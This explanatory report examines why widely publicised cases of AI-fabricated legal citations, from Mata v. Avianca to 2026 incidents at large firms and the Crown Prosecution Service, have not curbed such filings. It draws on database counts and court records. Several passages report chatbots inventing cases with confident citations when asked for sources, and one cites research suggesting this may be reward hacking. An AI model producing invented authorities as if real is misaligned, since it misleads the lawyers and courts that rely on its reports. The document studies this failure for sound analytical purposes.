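# Why widely publicized AI failures often fail to change professional practice

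## What was Mata v. Avianca, and what was it expected to change?

*Mata v. Avianca* was a personal-injury lawsuit in the federal trial court in Manhattan. It became widely known because of a March 2023 brief in which the plaintiff's lawyers relied on court decisions that ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, had made up. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000. News outlets around the world reported the story, and many commentators expected lawyers to be more careful afterward. Yet by June 2026 scholar Damien Charlotin's database listed 1,058 cases of AI misuse in court filings from the United States alone, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

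A hallucination is language model output that looks factual but is false or invented. One example is a fabricated citation, which refers to a court decision or other source that does not exist.

### What a citation is for

A legal citation identifies where a court decision is published. In *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines Co.*, 516 U.S. 217 (1996), the names are those of the parties, 516 is the volume, "U.S." is the series of reports that prints Supreme Court decisions, 217 is the page and 1996 is the year. Anyone with access to a law library or database can use the citation to look up the decision. According to the Claremont Colleges Library's guide for students, a citation also lets readers judge how much weight the source carries, based on the court and the date, and how directly it supports the point.

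American courts depend on genuine citations because much of their law consists of earlier decisions. Chen, Yin and Zhou (2026) write in *LegalCiteBench* that authority in a common-law system comes from specific past cases, so an argument depends on the cases behind it. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, equate a fabricated citation with pointing to made-up law. They mention an example from 2009, so fabricated citations are older than chatbots, but they were rare because a believable fake took effort to write and a lawyer had little to gain from it.

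### Why a language model can invent a case

A language model learns from an enormous body of text which words tend to follow others. Citations appear throughout that text in a regular format, so models learn the format easily. But no such pattern links a case's name to its volume and page number.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved that a model's rate of false output is at least roughly twice its error rate on an easier task, sorting true statements from plausible false ones. When facts follow no pattern, as with strangers' birthdays, a model has little basis for sorting them. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a model that has completed only the first stage of training should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. The page numbers of obscure court decisions seem to be the same kind of fact.

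Later training could in principle teach a model to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues argue that it often does the reverse, because most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". On such a test a guess with a 5% chance of being right is worth 0.05 points, and honesty is worth zero. The results of Chen and colleagues fit this. They asked 21 models, without access to search, to name the authorities on which real court opinions had relied. None scored above 7 out of 100. When 20 of those models failed at this or at a related case-matching task, they still gave a definite citation or case more than 94% of the time. (Some of those answers were real cases that the court had not cited, so this is not a rate of fabrication.)

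Asking AI models for sources seems to make fabrication worse. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tested open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, on 900 questions about US case law, science and medicine, with and without a request for citations. The request sharply raised fabrication in models that had gone through the later training stages but not in the untuned originals, and the two effects differed by 47.8 percentage points. Naboulsi does not settle the cause. Training may reward answers that only look well sourced, or the models may be following the instruction to supply citations.

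An incorrect case name is hard to spot by eye when it resembles a real one. *Better Call Reward (2026)* describes a legal model whose output included "Bowers v. Hardy", a name similar to that of the landmark case *Bowers v. Hardwick*. The incorrect name passed an automatic check of its form.

Newer models invent citations less often, though progress has been uneven. Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 document-drafting prompts to eight successive default versions of free ChatGPT. Around 25% of the citations from the GPT-3.5 versions, the generation current when the *Mata* brief was written, were false. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best version of mid-2024 and then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. The strongest models of late 2026 may have nearly stopped inventing citations, at least to statutes. In *NitiBench+ (2026)*, a test on Thai law, Claude Fable 5.1 cited 6,157 sections from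 memory and invented none, while the weaker GLM 5.3 Flash invented 14.9%. Court decisions are far more numerous than statute sections, so that result may not carry over to case law.

### The duty that already applied

Lawyers already had a duty to check the cases they cited. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer must sign every brief, or the party must if there is no lawyer. Whoever presents the brief certifies that, to the best of their knowledge after a reasonable inquiry, its legal claims are supported by existing law or by a serious argument for changing it. For a brief full of citations, a reasonable inquiry in practice means opening each source and confirming that it exists and supports the point.

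The duty continues after filing. "Later advocating" a paper counts as presenting it, so a lawyer who learns that a citation is bad and keeps relying on it can break the rule then too. The court may then impose a sanction, such as a fine, a reprimand or a referral to disciplinary authorities, but it must be no heavier than needed to deter that lawyer and others in the same position. The law firm normally shares the responsibility. Castel (2023), in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, based his decision on these existing duties and saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool for help.

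### From the injury to the fine

Roberto Mata alleged that a metal serving cart struck his knee on an Avianca flight from El Salvador to New York in August 2019. He sued in a New York state court in February 2022, and Avianca moved the case to federal court. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz of Levidow, Levidow & Oberman, was not admitted to practise there, so Peter LoDuca, a colleague of more than 25 years, became the lawyer of record while Schwartz kept doing the work. In January 2023 Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim as too late, because the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel, allows two years for bringing suit. Schwartz wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had suspended the two-year limit.

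The firm worked mainly in state courts, and its research service, Fastcase, gave it only limited access to federal decisions. Schwartz had heard of ChatGPT from his family and the press and thought it was a kind of super search engine. ChatGPT answered his first question with a general discussion that cited no cases. He then typed requests such as "provide case law" and "show me more cases", and, in Castel's words, "the chatbot complied by making them up." Schwartz never had the full text of any of these decisions. LoDuca checked the brief for style and grammar and signed it on March 1 without reading any of the cases it cited.

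Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases, and that the few they found did not support the points they were cited for. LoDuca passed this reply to Schwartz without reading it. Schwartz read it, but neither withdrew the brief. On April 11 and 12 Castel ordered LoDuca to produce copies of the decisions. LoDuca got an extension by falsely claiming to be on vacation (Schwartz was the one away). On April 25 he filed an affidavit that Schwartz had written, with excerpts from the supposed opinions attached. The software developer Simon Willison went through the filings that May and pointed out, in *Lawyer cites fake cases invented by ChatGPT, judge is not amused*, that five of the attachments were screenshots that still showed a button from the ChatGPT page.

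The opinions themselves contained errors that a reader could have noticed. *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* begins as a suit over the death of a man named Varghese, then becomes a different Varghese's complaint about losing his seat on an overbooked flight. The citation given for it, 925 F.3d 1339, belongs to an unrelated decision by a different court. *Petersen v. Iran Air* cites itself as precedent.

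On May 4, Castel ordered LoDuca to explain why he should not be punished. The lawyers did not admit that the cases were bogus until May 25. The matter had become so well known by the June 8 hearing that the courtroom was full. Schwartz said he had not understood that ChatGPT could fabricate cases. Neumeister (2023) reported in *Lawyers tell angry New York judge that A.I. tricked them* that the firm's lawyer attributed the episode to "carelessness, not bad faith".

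Castel disagreed. On June 22 he dismissed Mata's claim because it was filed too late and, in a separate opinion, imposed the $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and the firm together. He also made them write to Mata and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He kept the sum low because he believed the lawyers' remorse, they had clean records and nothing to gain financially, the firm had already arranged training, and Avianca had not asked for its costs. He also considered the publicity when deciding how much it would take to deter these particular lawyers.

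### Not checking, and then standing by the cases

Castel fined the lawyers for bad faith, not simply for using ChatGPT or failing to check it. He wrote that the record would look quite different if they had admitted what they had done soon after Avianca's reply or his own April orders. The timing mattered legally because the court had raised the question of sanctions itself, so it could punish only bad faith. Sloppy research by Schwartz would only have been unreasonable. He acted in bad faith because he had looked for *Varghese*, failed to find it, and kept quiet about that while vouching for the case.

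The two errors are a little hard to separate, though. For LoDuca, signing the March brief was already bad faith, since he had made no inquiry of any kind. And Castel noted that Schwartz's testimony leaves it unclear whether he looked for *Varghese* in April or before the brief was filed. If he looked before, he did check, could not find the case, and filed anyway. He had also confirmed two of ChatGPT's other cases on Fastcase. So the version most people remember, that he didn't check, may be too simple.

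### What the coverage was supposed to do

*The ChatGPT Lawyer Explains Himself* (Weiser and Schweber, 2023) gathered reactions at the time of the hearing. Stephen Gillers, who teaches legal ethics at New York University, thought the worldwide publicity had one benefit, deterrence. Rebecca Roiphe of New York Law School thought the case had made the responsible use of chatbots an urgent issue for the profession. In Above the Law's *What Could Possibly Go Wrong When A Lawyer Relies On ChatGPT* (2023), a firm that already told lawyers in its webinars to validate everything said it would make the story a permanent part of the course. Individual judges soon began to issue standing orders on AI, which apply to every case before them. Alex Su of the legal software company Ironclad, quoted in Legal Dive, feared instead that most lawyers would conclude they should never trust AI.

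Willison gave the most definite reason to expect the coverage to work. He thought people would heed a story more than a notice, and that the Mata story would spread far enough to "hopefully inoculate a lot of lawyers and other professionals". ChatGPT's page already carried a notice that its output might be inaccurate, but software designers know that users ignore notices. Two years later, in *AI Hallucination Cases*, Willison (2025) looked at Charlotin's database, which then held 116 cases, 20 of them from that month, and called his earlier assumption naive. He guessed that searching for precedent takes so much of a lawyer's time that the tools stay tempting despite the cautionary tales.

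That guess points to three possible effects of publicity that the early hopes did not distinguish. Publicity might change what people know, such as that a chatbot can invent a case. It might change what they intend to do, such as check every citation. Or it might change their workflow, meaning the sequence of steps, people and checks involved in writing and signing a brief. Schwartz attributed his mistake to a lack of knowledge, saying it had never crossed his mind that the cases could be made up. News coverage can correct that, although Castel found it highly dubious that Schwartz still believed the cases were real by May. Schwartz also stated an intention in his affidavit, promising never to use such a tool again without "absolute verification", as Legal Dive reported.

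According to Schwartz, LoDuca did not know how the research had been done, so an article about chatbots would have given him no particular reason to distrust this brief. A habit of opening the cited cases before signing might have stopped the filing. The firm's remedies included training, which addressed its lawyers' knowledge, and a larger Fastcase subscription, which expanded what they could look up in their daily work.

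Even people close to the case who knew about the fake decisions and meant well sometimes mishandled them. The lawyers who defended Schwartz and the firm before Castel listed three of the decisions in their own brief's table of authorities, an innocent mistake that they caught and corrected themselves. Castel then appended the fake *Varghese* opinion to his ruling, with a watermark forbidding anyone to cite it. Westlaw and Lexis, the two big legal databases, still loaded its text and put live links on the citations inside it, according to UNC Law Library. Within a few days, both had replaced the text with a picture of it.

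## How often have fabricated citations been filed since, and by whom?

The fullest record of fabricated citations filed since *Mata* is the database kept by Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher at HEC Paris. In late December 2025 it held 712 decisions from around the world. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that it held 2,203 by October 2026, of which 1,264 dated from that year. In mid-November, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) put the total less exactly, at more than 2,000, with licensed lawyers involved in more than 800.

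The dated figures below give an idea of the pace. Derek Jones quoted the July 2025 figure on a mailing list about system safety. The October 2025 figure comes from The Star's *Mistake-filled legal briefs show the limits of relying on AI tools* (2025), the May 2026 figure from Charlotin's own page, and the last from Vaquill, a company that sells legal data.

| Date | Decisions in the database | Added per day since the previous row |
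|---|---|---|
| 16 July 2025 | 212 | |
| 31 October 2025 | at least 490 | 2.6 |
| Late December 2025 | 712 | about 4 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | about 5 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |

The additions sped up during 2025 and then held at about five a day. So the total is still climbing, but it may have stopped accelerating. (Or five a day may be about as many as Charlotin can find and enter.)

Decisions also reach the database late. The October total includes 1,264 decisions from 2026 and 939 from earlier years, but Charlotin knew of only 712 when 2025 ended. About 227 older decisions, nearly a quarter of the pre-2026 decisions now on record, turned up afterward. They make up 15% of everything added in 2026, so the growth between the two snapshots somewhat overstates the number of new decisions. But the 2026 figure is also incomplete and will keep rising after the year ends.

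### What counts as an entry

Each entry is a decision by a court or tribunal. Charlotin includes a decision if it discusses AI use more than in passing and finds or implies that a party relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's accusation is normally not enough, though Charlotin makes some exceptions, which he describes as judgment calls. *Mata* is a single entry, even though it lists ten fabricated cases, seven misrepresented ones and a false quotation. A brief with fabricated citations is missing if nobody noticed them, or if the lawyer withdrew the brief and the judge never wrote about it.

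Many of the entries involve no lawyer, and many end in a warning, although people sometimes describe them as sanctions against lawyers. Of the 587 entries that Vaquill found for US lawyers in October 2026, Charlotin had marked 116 as leading to a professional sanction. Not all entries concern fabricated citations. According to Demir, in 933 of the 2,203 matters someone cited a real authority for a point it does not support. One of the oldest entries dates from April 2023, two months before Castel's ruling, when Brazil's top electoral court fined a lawyer for submitting a fable co-written with ChatGPT.

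Other trackers count different things. Liu and colleagues merged their own search results with Charlotin's data and counted more than 1,000 filings with fabricated citations. In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee knew of two or three cases in February 2025 and expected better technology to have largely solved the problem by now. Lee (2026) reports in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* that his list reached 100 entries that October, including suspected and disputed incidents.

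### People without lawyers, and small firms

Most US entries involve pro se litigants, people who represent themselves in court. Vaquill counted 885 of these entries and 587 involving lawyers, a split of roughly 60% to 40%. For Britain, Lee attributes 64% of entries to people representing themselves and 18% to lawyers, with the rest mixed or unclear.

Lee warns that such shares do not show which group is more error-prone, since they also depend on how much each group files. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, found that self-represented parties accounted for 16.8% of US federal civil cases in the 2025 fiscal year, excluding prisoners' cases. With about a sixth of the cases and 60% of the entries, they do seem more error-prone. But the database also covers state courts, where far more people go without a lawyer, so the real gap is probably smaller. The pro se entries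 are weak evidence about professional practice, so the lawyers' entries are more relevant here.

*Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, by Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, is the most careful study of these filings. Pfefferkorn downloaded the database on October 9, 2025 and kept the US cases that involved a lawyer or paralegal. After she removed a duplicate and two cases that turned out to be pro se, 114 remained, with orders dating from June 2023 to October 2025. She read the orders, checked the docket when an order did not identify the lawyer, and found each firm's size from its website or a directory, though she sometimes had to guess that a lawyer worked alone. Because a few cases involved several firms, the sample included 129 firms and government offices.

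Sixty-five of the 129 were solo practices and 51 were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers, so 90% were small. Only two had more than 1,000 lawyers. The lawyer at fault represented the plaintiff in 56% of the cases and the defendant in 31%. Five lawyers appeared more than once. Four had two cases each, and the fifth, a family-court lawyer, had four within 30 days, probably too soon for the first ruling to have influenced the later filings.

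Only 34 of the 114 cases identified the AI tool. Of these, 18 mentioned ChatGPT, six mentioned Westlaw's AI products and five mentioned Anthropic's Claude. A year later, by Vaquill's count, 117 of the 587 US lawyer entries named a tool. About half of those 117 mentioned ChatGPT or another GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 mentioned a product sold specifically to lawyers. ChatGPT may lead only because more lawyers use it, or because lawyers are more willing to admit using it.

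Small firms make up 90% of Pfefferkorn's sample, slightly less than their share of all US law firms. The US Census Bureau's *Statistics of U.S. Businesses* for 2005 counted 168,646 law firms, and only 4.5% of them had 20 or more employees, including secretaries. If AI errors were spread randomly across firms, small firms should have made up more than 95% of the sample.

Counting firms isn't very fair, though, because a firm with a thousand lawyers has many more chances to go wrong than a lawyer working alone. The State Bar of California's *Bar Brief 3* allows a rough comparison by lawyer. It reports that 21% of the state's active lawyers are in solo practice and 37% are in law firms, which it breaks down by size. From these figures, about 63% of private practitioners work alone or in firms of up to 10 lawyers, and about 76% work alone or in firms of up to 50. For Pfefferkorn's cut-off of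 25 lawyers, the share is perhaps 70%. Firms with more than 200 lawyers employ about 17% of private practitioners, and they made up 5% of the private firms in her sample.

If California is typical, lawyers in small practices turn up in these cases perhaps four or five times as often per head as lawyers in the largest firms. That doesn't show that a brief from a small firm is more likely to contain fabricated citations, because many big-firm lawyers work on deals and rarely file anything in court. Small firms may also be caught more often, since a small firm that sues a large company will often face opponents with the staff and subscriptions to look up every case.

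### Does the rise mean that nobody learned?

Liu and colleagues treat the growing number of filings as evidence against a common prediction, that better models and high-profile sanctions would make the problem fade. Pfefferkorn concludes that some lawyers clearly never read the news stories and then become the next one. The coverage certainly did not stop the filings. But lawyers could be checking more than they did in 2023 and the count could still go up, because it depends on several other things. It is roughly a product:

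*recorded cases = filings × share drafted with AI × chance that an AI draft contains an invented citation × share of those drafts filed unchecked × share that a court detects and writes about*

Only the unchecked share measures whether people verify their citations, and nobody observes it directly.

The number of federal civil cases has barely risen since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, compared the quarters before and after the release, again excluding prisoners' cases, and found an average rise of 2.9%. Cases brought by pro se plaintiffs rose by 54.7%, from 4,152 to 6,423 a quarter, while cases brought by lawyers fell slightly. Shah and Levy found that cases also had more docket entries, such as motions, responses and orders, in their first 180 days. By spring 2025, cases with lawyers averaged 22.5 entries, up from 18.2 before ChatGPT, and pro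 se cases averaged 23.3, up from 16.9.

The share of complaints drafted with AI has grown much faster. Shah and Levy randomly sampled 200 federal civil complaints from each year from 2019 to 2026 and ran them through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI text. They counted a complaint if Pangram gave any chance above zero that AI had generated its contents. The share rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 3.5% in 2024, 10.5% in 2025 and 18.0% in the first months of 2026.

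Pangram seems to raise few false alarms on legal writing, since it flagged only one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022, when there was little AI text to find. But people who read a lot of chatbot prose may start to write like it, and a test on old complaints doesn't show whether Pangram would wrongly flag their work. The small sample is a bigger worry. The 18% represents 36 documents, and the usual margin of error gives a range of about 13% to 24%.

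It is also an imperfect measure. A complaint mostly sets out facts, while the fake citations in *Mata* were in a brief that argued a point of law. A positive result doesn't show whether AI supplied the legal authorities or only edited the prose, and a lawyer who takes cases from a chatbot but writes the text without it would probably escape detection. The complaints also came from a public archive filled largely by lawyers, journalists and researchers, so it has too few pro se documents. If pro se litigants use AI more than lawyers do, the true share for all complaints is higher.

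Cohen-Sasson used a different method and got a figure of the same order. He measured three features of style in 12,842 pro se complaints: how much sentence length varies, how often words typical of chatbots appear, and how varied the vocabulary is. He set a threshold using complaints from before ChatGPT's release. Among complaints not written on a court's standard form, the share above the threshold rose by 13.9 percentage points after the release. The rise was 10.3 points with a stricter threshold and 15.4 with a looser one. Complaints above the threshold also cited more law, with a median of 6.0 citations per 1,000 words against 4.4 in the others from the same period.

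Neither study measures AI use in lawyers' briefs. Surveys suggest that lawyers' use is high and growing. Hicks cites one from summer 2026 in which 96% of summer associates, the law students who work at firms between academic years, said they used AI at work, up from 80% the year before.

The chance that a draft contains an invented citation depends on how many citations it has as well as on the model's error rate. In their ChatGPT experiment, Liu and colleagues looked up more than 8,000 citations in Westlaw and CourtListener, a free archive of court decisions. They counted a citation as false if no such case existed or if the name did not match the volume and page. The false citation rate was 1.23% for the best version and 6.57% for GPT-5.1, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.001).

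If a brief has 15 citations, each with the same independent chance of being invented, the chance that at least one is invented is about 17% at the lower rate (1 − (1 − 0.0123)¹⁵) and about 64% at the higher rate (1 − (1 − 0.0657)¹⁵). The true chances are probably somewhat lower because errors are likely to cluster, as a model with little information about a topic may invent several cases on it.

Newer models also put more citations into each document. At the lower error rate, going from 15 citations to 30 raises the chance of at least one fabricated citation from 17% to 31%, so a longer list can offset part of the gain from a better model. The cases are also less familiar, so a lawyer skimming the draft would recognize fewer of the names. The GPT-3.5 versions mostly cited landmark cases, and the median case had been cited more than 500 times, compared with 105 times for one GPT-4o version.

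The models of 2026 may make fewer of these errors, as the Thai test of statute citations suggests, but they may still cite real cases for the wrong point. Demir took 5,314 passages from court opinions, removed the description of what a cited case had decided, and asked models to pick the right description from a list. For 1,670 of the passages, the list left out the right description, so the correct answer was "none of these". Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash picked a wrong description for 38% of those passages. GPT-4o-mini, a much older model, did so for 86%, and the four other generative models were in between.

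Those numbers don't apply to briefs, because the test was multiple choice and Demir ran mostly cheap models on low reasoning settings. But Hicks describes tests of AI-written briefs in which even the best models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had since set aside. A search for the case name will not catch this, because the case exists. If lawyers move to better models, the database may record fewer fabricated citations and more misrepresented authorities, and courts may miss more of the errors.

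The share of outright fabrications that get detected has probably risen, partly because of *Mata*. A judge who can't find a case now has reason to suspect fabrication as well as a typing error, and opponents have a stronger motive to check. In June 2026 the ABA Journal reported, in an article that Currier (2026) reposted, that courts had begun to admonish lawyers for failing to spot fake citations in the other side's filings. At least two judges had denied such lawyers their fees or other relief. According to Currier, the New York Times had already written about "vigilante lawyers" who expose AI errors in court documents. Charlotin is also regularly in the news and invites readers to send in cases missing from the database. Publicity can therefore increase the number of cases counted.

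The following example shows how the count can rise while lawyers become more careful. The AI shares are Shah and Levy's for 2024 and 2026, and the 17% comes from the calculation above. The other inputs are made up.

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Filings | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Share drafted with AI | 3.5% | 18% |
| Chance that a draft contains an invention | 17% | 17% |
| Share of those drafts filed unchecked | 30% | 15% |
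| Share that a court detects and writes about | 10% | 20% |
| **Recorded cases** | **18** | **92** |

In this example, lawyers have learned something, since the unchecked share halves, but the number of recorded cases still grows fivefold. Better detection accounts for only part of that growth. The number of bad filings that reach the court, detected or not, also rises from about 180 to about 460, which leaves judges worse off.

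Vaquill counts 4 US lawyer entries in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 by October 12, 2026. The first two figures are less reliable because Charlotin presumably had to find the older cases in retrospect; The Star reported in October 2025 that he had catalogued his cases in the past six months. At the same pace, 2026 would end with about 460 entries, 2.2 times as many as 2025. Over the same period, the share of complaints with AI text grew by a factor of 1.7, which leaves a factor of 1.3 for everything else, including better detection. If courts had caught a 50% larger share of the bad filings than the year before, and nothing else had changed, the share of filings with AI text that lawyers left unchecked would have fallen by about 13%.

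This calculation is uncertain. If late additions raise the 2026 figure by a third, as they did for the 712, the leftover factor is about 1.7, and detection would have to improve a lot more to explain it. Shah and Levy's samples contain 21 AI-flagged complaints for 2025 and 36 for 2026, so the true growth in AI use could be anything from almost nothing to nearly threefold. The data are compatible with lawyers checking citations either more or less than they used to.

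Lawyers, unlike most pro se litigants, heard about *Mata* from the trade press, ethics opinions and training courses. If this publicity had made lawyers much more careful, their share of the US entries should have fallen noticeably. In October 2025 Pfefferkorn found 114 lawyer cases and 160 pro se cases, and a year later Vaquill counted 587 and 885. Both groups had grown about fivefold, and the lawyers' share had fallen only from 42% to 40%. These numbers suggest that publicity had no large effect, unless lawyers took up AI faster than pro se litigants during that year or judges began to check lawyers' briefs more closely.

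Checking a random sample of filings every year, whether or not anyone had complained about them, would give better evidence. Ash (2026), in *What A Court Doc Audit Reveals About Erroneous Filings*, starts from a similar question, asking what a careful audit of a thousand recent court documents would find. An audit doesn't depend on someone having already noticed a fabricated citation. It would still miss the lawyers who changed their habits, because invented cases deleted before filing never appear in a court record.

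## Why has it happened in large firms and government offices that had policies?

Large firms and government offices account for few of the recorded cases, but publicity was most likely to work there. They can afford to write rules on AI, run training courses and hire staff to check citations, and their lawyers have probably heard of *Mata*. Several of their failures are also well documented, because judges demanded detailed explanations of how the false material had reached the court.

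### An outline passed between two firms

*Lacey v. State Farm* was an insurance dispute in federal court in California. Two firms represented the plaintiff because one of her lawyers had moved from Ellis George to the much larger K&L Gates earlier in the case. In April 2025 Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge whom the court had appointed to settle disputes over evidence, asked for short briefs on whether State Farm could withhold certain documents.

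Trent Copeland of Ellis George used several AI tools to produce an "outline" for the plaintiff's brief and sent it to lawyers at K&L Gates, who worked it into the text. In his sanctions order for the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2025), Wilner found that apparently nobody at either firm had checked the research. The K&L Gates lawyers did not know Copeland had used AI and did not ask. About nine of the brief's 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the authorities did not exist.

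Wilner received the brief around noon on April 14, thought its authorities looked persuasive and went to Westlaw to read them. He could not find one decision, *Booth v. Allstate*, and a long quotation attributed to a real decision was not in it. At about 4 p.m. he emailed the lawyers about both problems. Two hours later they sent a new version that fixed those two but still contained about half a dozen other AI errors. In the covering email, they described the two bad references as "inadvertently included" and did not mention AI. They had apparently treated Wilner's two examples as a complete list. He learned of the other errors only after he had ordered sworn statements and told one of the senior lawyers to check every citation personally.

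Wilner thought the resubmission was perhaps the worst part. He threw out the briefs, refused the plaintiff the documents she wanted and ordered the two firms to pay $31,100, most of it to cover his own fees. He called the episode a "collective debacle" and did not penalize any individual lawyer.

He did not discuss whether either firm had an AI policy. But a policy telling lawyers to verify AI output would have done little to help the K&L Gates lawyers, who thought the outline was a colleague's research. They needed a rule requiring them to check every citation, whatever its source.

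### A firm with a policy, training and a second review

Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading Wall Street firm that advises OpenAI, did have such a rule. On April 9, 2026, it filed an emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy court for the liquidators of Prince Global Holdings. Boies Schiller Flexner, the opposing firm, noticed errors in the motion. Andrew Dietderich, the Sullivan & Cromwell partner in charge, heard about them on April 16 and apologized to the judge in a letter two days later.

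Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency 'Please Don't Sanction Us For All These AI Hallucinations' Letter* (2026) quotes the firm's explanation. The firm had two compulsory training modules, tracked who completed them, and told lawyers in its office manual to "trust nothing and verify everything". The lawyers who prepared the motion did not follow the AI policy. The firm also had a general procedure for checking citations in its filings, but it missed the AI errors and others that people seem to have made.

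Dietderich attached roughly 40 corrections to the motion and several related papers. The errors included wrong page and volume numbers and quotations that were not in the cited cases. Global Legal Post's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for AI hallucinations in letter to US court* adds that the motion misquoted the Bankruptcy Code, the statute under which the liquidators were asking for help. PYMNTS noted that Dietderich did not identify the AI tool.

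Sullivan & Cromwell's ordinary citation review was missing mistakes even where AI was apparently not involved. According to Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case*, the firm rechecked everything it had filed in the matter and found no other errors that it attributed to AI. Yet the list of corrections also covers the petition, two procedural motions and some declarations. Before AI, a weak review mostly missed wrong page numbers, which embarrass a firm but rarely mislead a judge. Weak review became a much more serious problem once drafts could contain invented law.

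Dietderich's account calls for some caution, since a firm that hopes to avoid a sanction has good reason to describe its rules as sound and the failure as a departure from them. But his admission about the second review was unflattering, and the firm could have left the review out if it had wanted only to blame a few careless drafters.

### The chair of the AI subcommittee

Richard Rollo, the lawyer at fault in *Leiske v. Kidd*, knew more about AI than most of his colleagues at Richards, Layton & Finger, a prominent Delaware firm where he was a partner. He represented the plaintiffs in a dispute over the advance payment of legal fees. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the brief was produced, based on the court's opinion of November 13, 2026. Rollo chaired the firm's AI subcommittee and was leading a trial of Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search tool that the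 firm had not approved for general use. He used it to help draft and condense his arguments, and he gave the citation check to a junior attorney and a paralegal.

Rollo filed the brief on January 22, 2026. Five days later the defendants' lawyers told the court that it contained fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented statements of law. The next day Rollo admitted that he had used AI without verifying the citations, pointed to the paralegal's review and filed a corrected brief. Vice Chancellor Lori Will (2026) explained in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al.* that the correction removed the quotation marks around the false statements but kept the statements. One was that Delaware courts recognize that company leaders' financial interests almost always align with the company's. The cited decision, *Perconti v. Thornton Oil*, does not contain that idea and concerns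 the use of company funds for someone's personal benefit.

Deleting the quotation marks made the errors harder to find. A reader can search a decision for quoted words in seconds, but has to read it to check a paraphrase. When the defendants objected again, Rollo complained that they should have discussed the matter with him before going to the court, and insisted that the authorities were real and supported his arguments. Will replied in July that there was "nothing to negotiate" when a lawyer has given a court false citations, and that a lawyer cannot pass the duty of checking to a paralegal, let alone to an AI program.

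Law360's *Richards Layton Apologizes For AI Errors In Chancery Case* reports that Rollo and the firm apologized and asked Will not to impose sanctions. In November she fined Rollo $2,500 for carelessly failing to verify the brief. She did not penalize the firm, according to Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500*, although Delaware's version of Rule 11 normally holds a firm jointly responsible.

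The chair of an AI subcommittee presumably knew that AI tools can invent law. He had also assigned the citation check to particular people, so the problem was not simply that nobody was responsible for it. Rollo knew which passages the tool had rewritten, but a junior attorney who receives a partner's draft may not, which could explain why the check failed. But that would not explain the correction. By then the defendants had identified specific false statements, and Rollo could have read the cited decisions.

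### Government lawyers

The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which handles most criminal prosecutions in England and Wales, made the same kind of mistake in two separate cases. In June 2025 it filed a document opposing appeals by two people against extradition to Romania, and two of the decisions cited in it did not exist. Legal Cheek's *CPS caught using fake AI cases in High Court* (2026) reports that a junior barrister then copied both into another document, and that nobody spotted them when the High Court considered whether to let the appeals go ahead. According to the AI Incident Database, the CPS attributed the error to inadequate verification by a reviewing lawyer, so a reviewer had been involved, as at Sullivan & Cromwell.

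In a letter of March 3, 2026, the CPS accepted that the citations were wrong, the Law Gazette reported. According to Legal Futures' *CPS admits putting hallucinated cases before High Court*, the CPS told the judge that AI may have been the immediate source of the error but that the "operative cause was human error", and it presented the episode as an isolated incident.

Seven weeks after that letter, another CPS lawyer relied on a fictitious case. This account comes from the High Court's judgment in *R (LYC) v Director of Public Prosecutions* [2026] EWHC 2778 (Admin), which Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026) summarizes. The CPS had charged a boy over something he allegedly did when he was 11, and his lawyers asked it to reconsider. On April 21, 2026, Ravinder Dhillon, a senior prosecutor, decided to continue and wrote a document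 giving her reasons. It cited *R v J* [2024] EWCA Crim 3529, which does not exist, three times. The Chief Crown Prosecutor confirmed her decision six days later. The CPS did not send the document until October 7 to the boy's lawyers, who found the problem.

Dhillon said she had meant a real decision from 15 years earlier, according to the Ukrainian legal newspaper Закон і Бізнес, *Прецедент, якого не існує* (2026). The judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory" but ruled that the error had not affected the outcome. The Guardian, which both Bot Mutiny and the Ukrainian paper cite, understood that the reference came from an AI-generated answer in an internet search.

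The CPS told the press that it had strict rules barring staff from using AI to make legal decisions and requiring a person to check whatever it produces. But someone who reads an AI-written answer above a list of search results may not think of that as using AI, and so may not think of the rules. After the case, the CPS reminded staff to cite decisions only from reliable legal sources, which is easier to follow because it applies to every citation and tells people where to look. A procedure for checking court filings might also have missed the false case, because it was in an internal record of reasons.

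Brinsa describes two summaries published in 2026 by the US Justice Department's Office of Professional Responsibility, which investigates misconduct by the department's own lawyers. In one case, a federal government lawyer filed a document with fabricated quotations and misstated decisions. When the court demanded an explanation, he said he had filed a draft by mistake, and did not reveal that the errors came from an AI platform. At a hearing, he also made false statements about his AI use. The investigators found that he had knowingly and intentionally violated his professional obligations, and referred the matter to the department's disciplinary unit.

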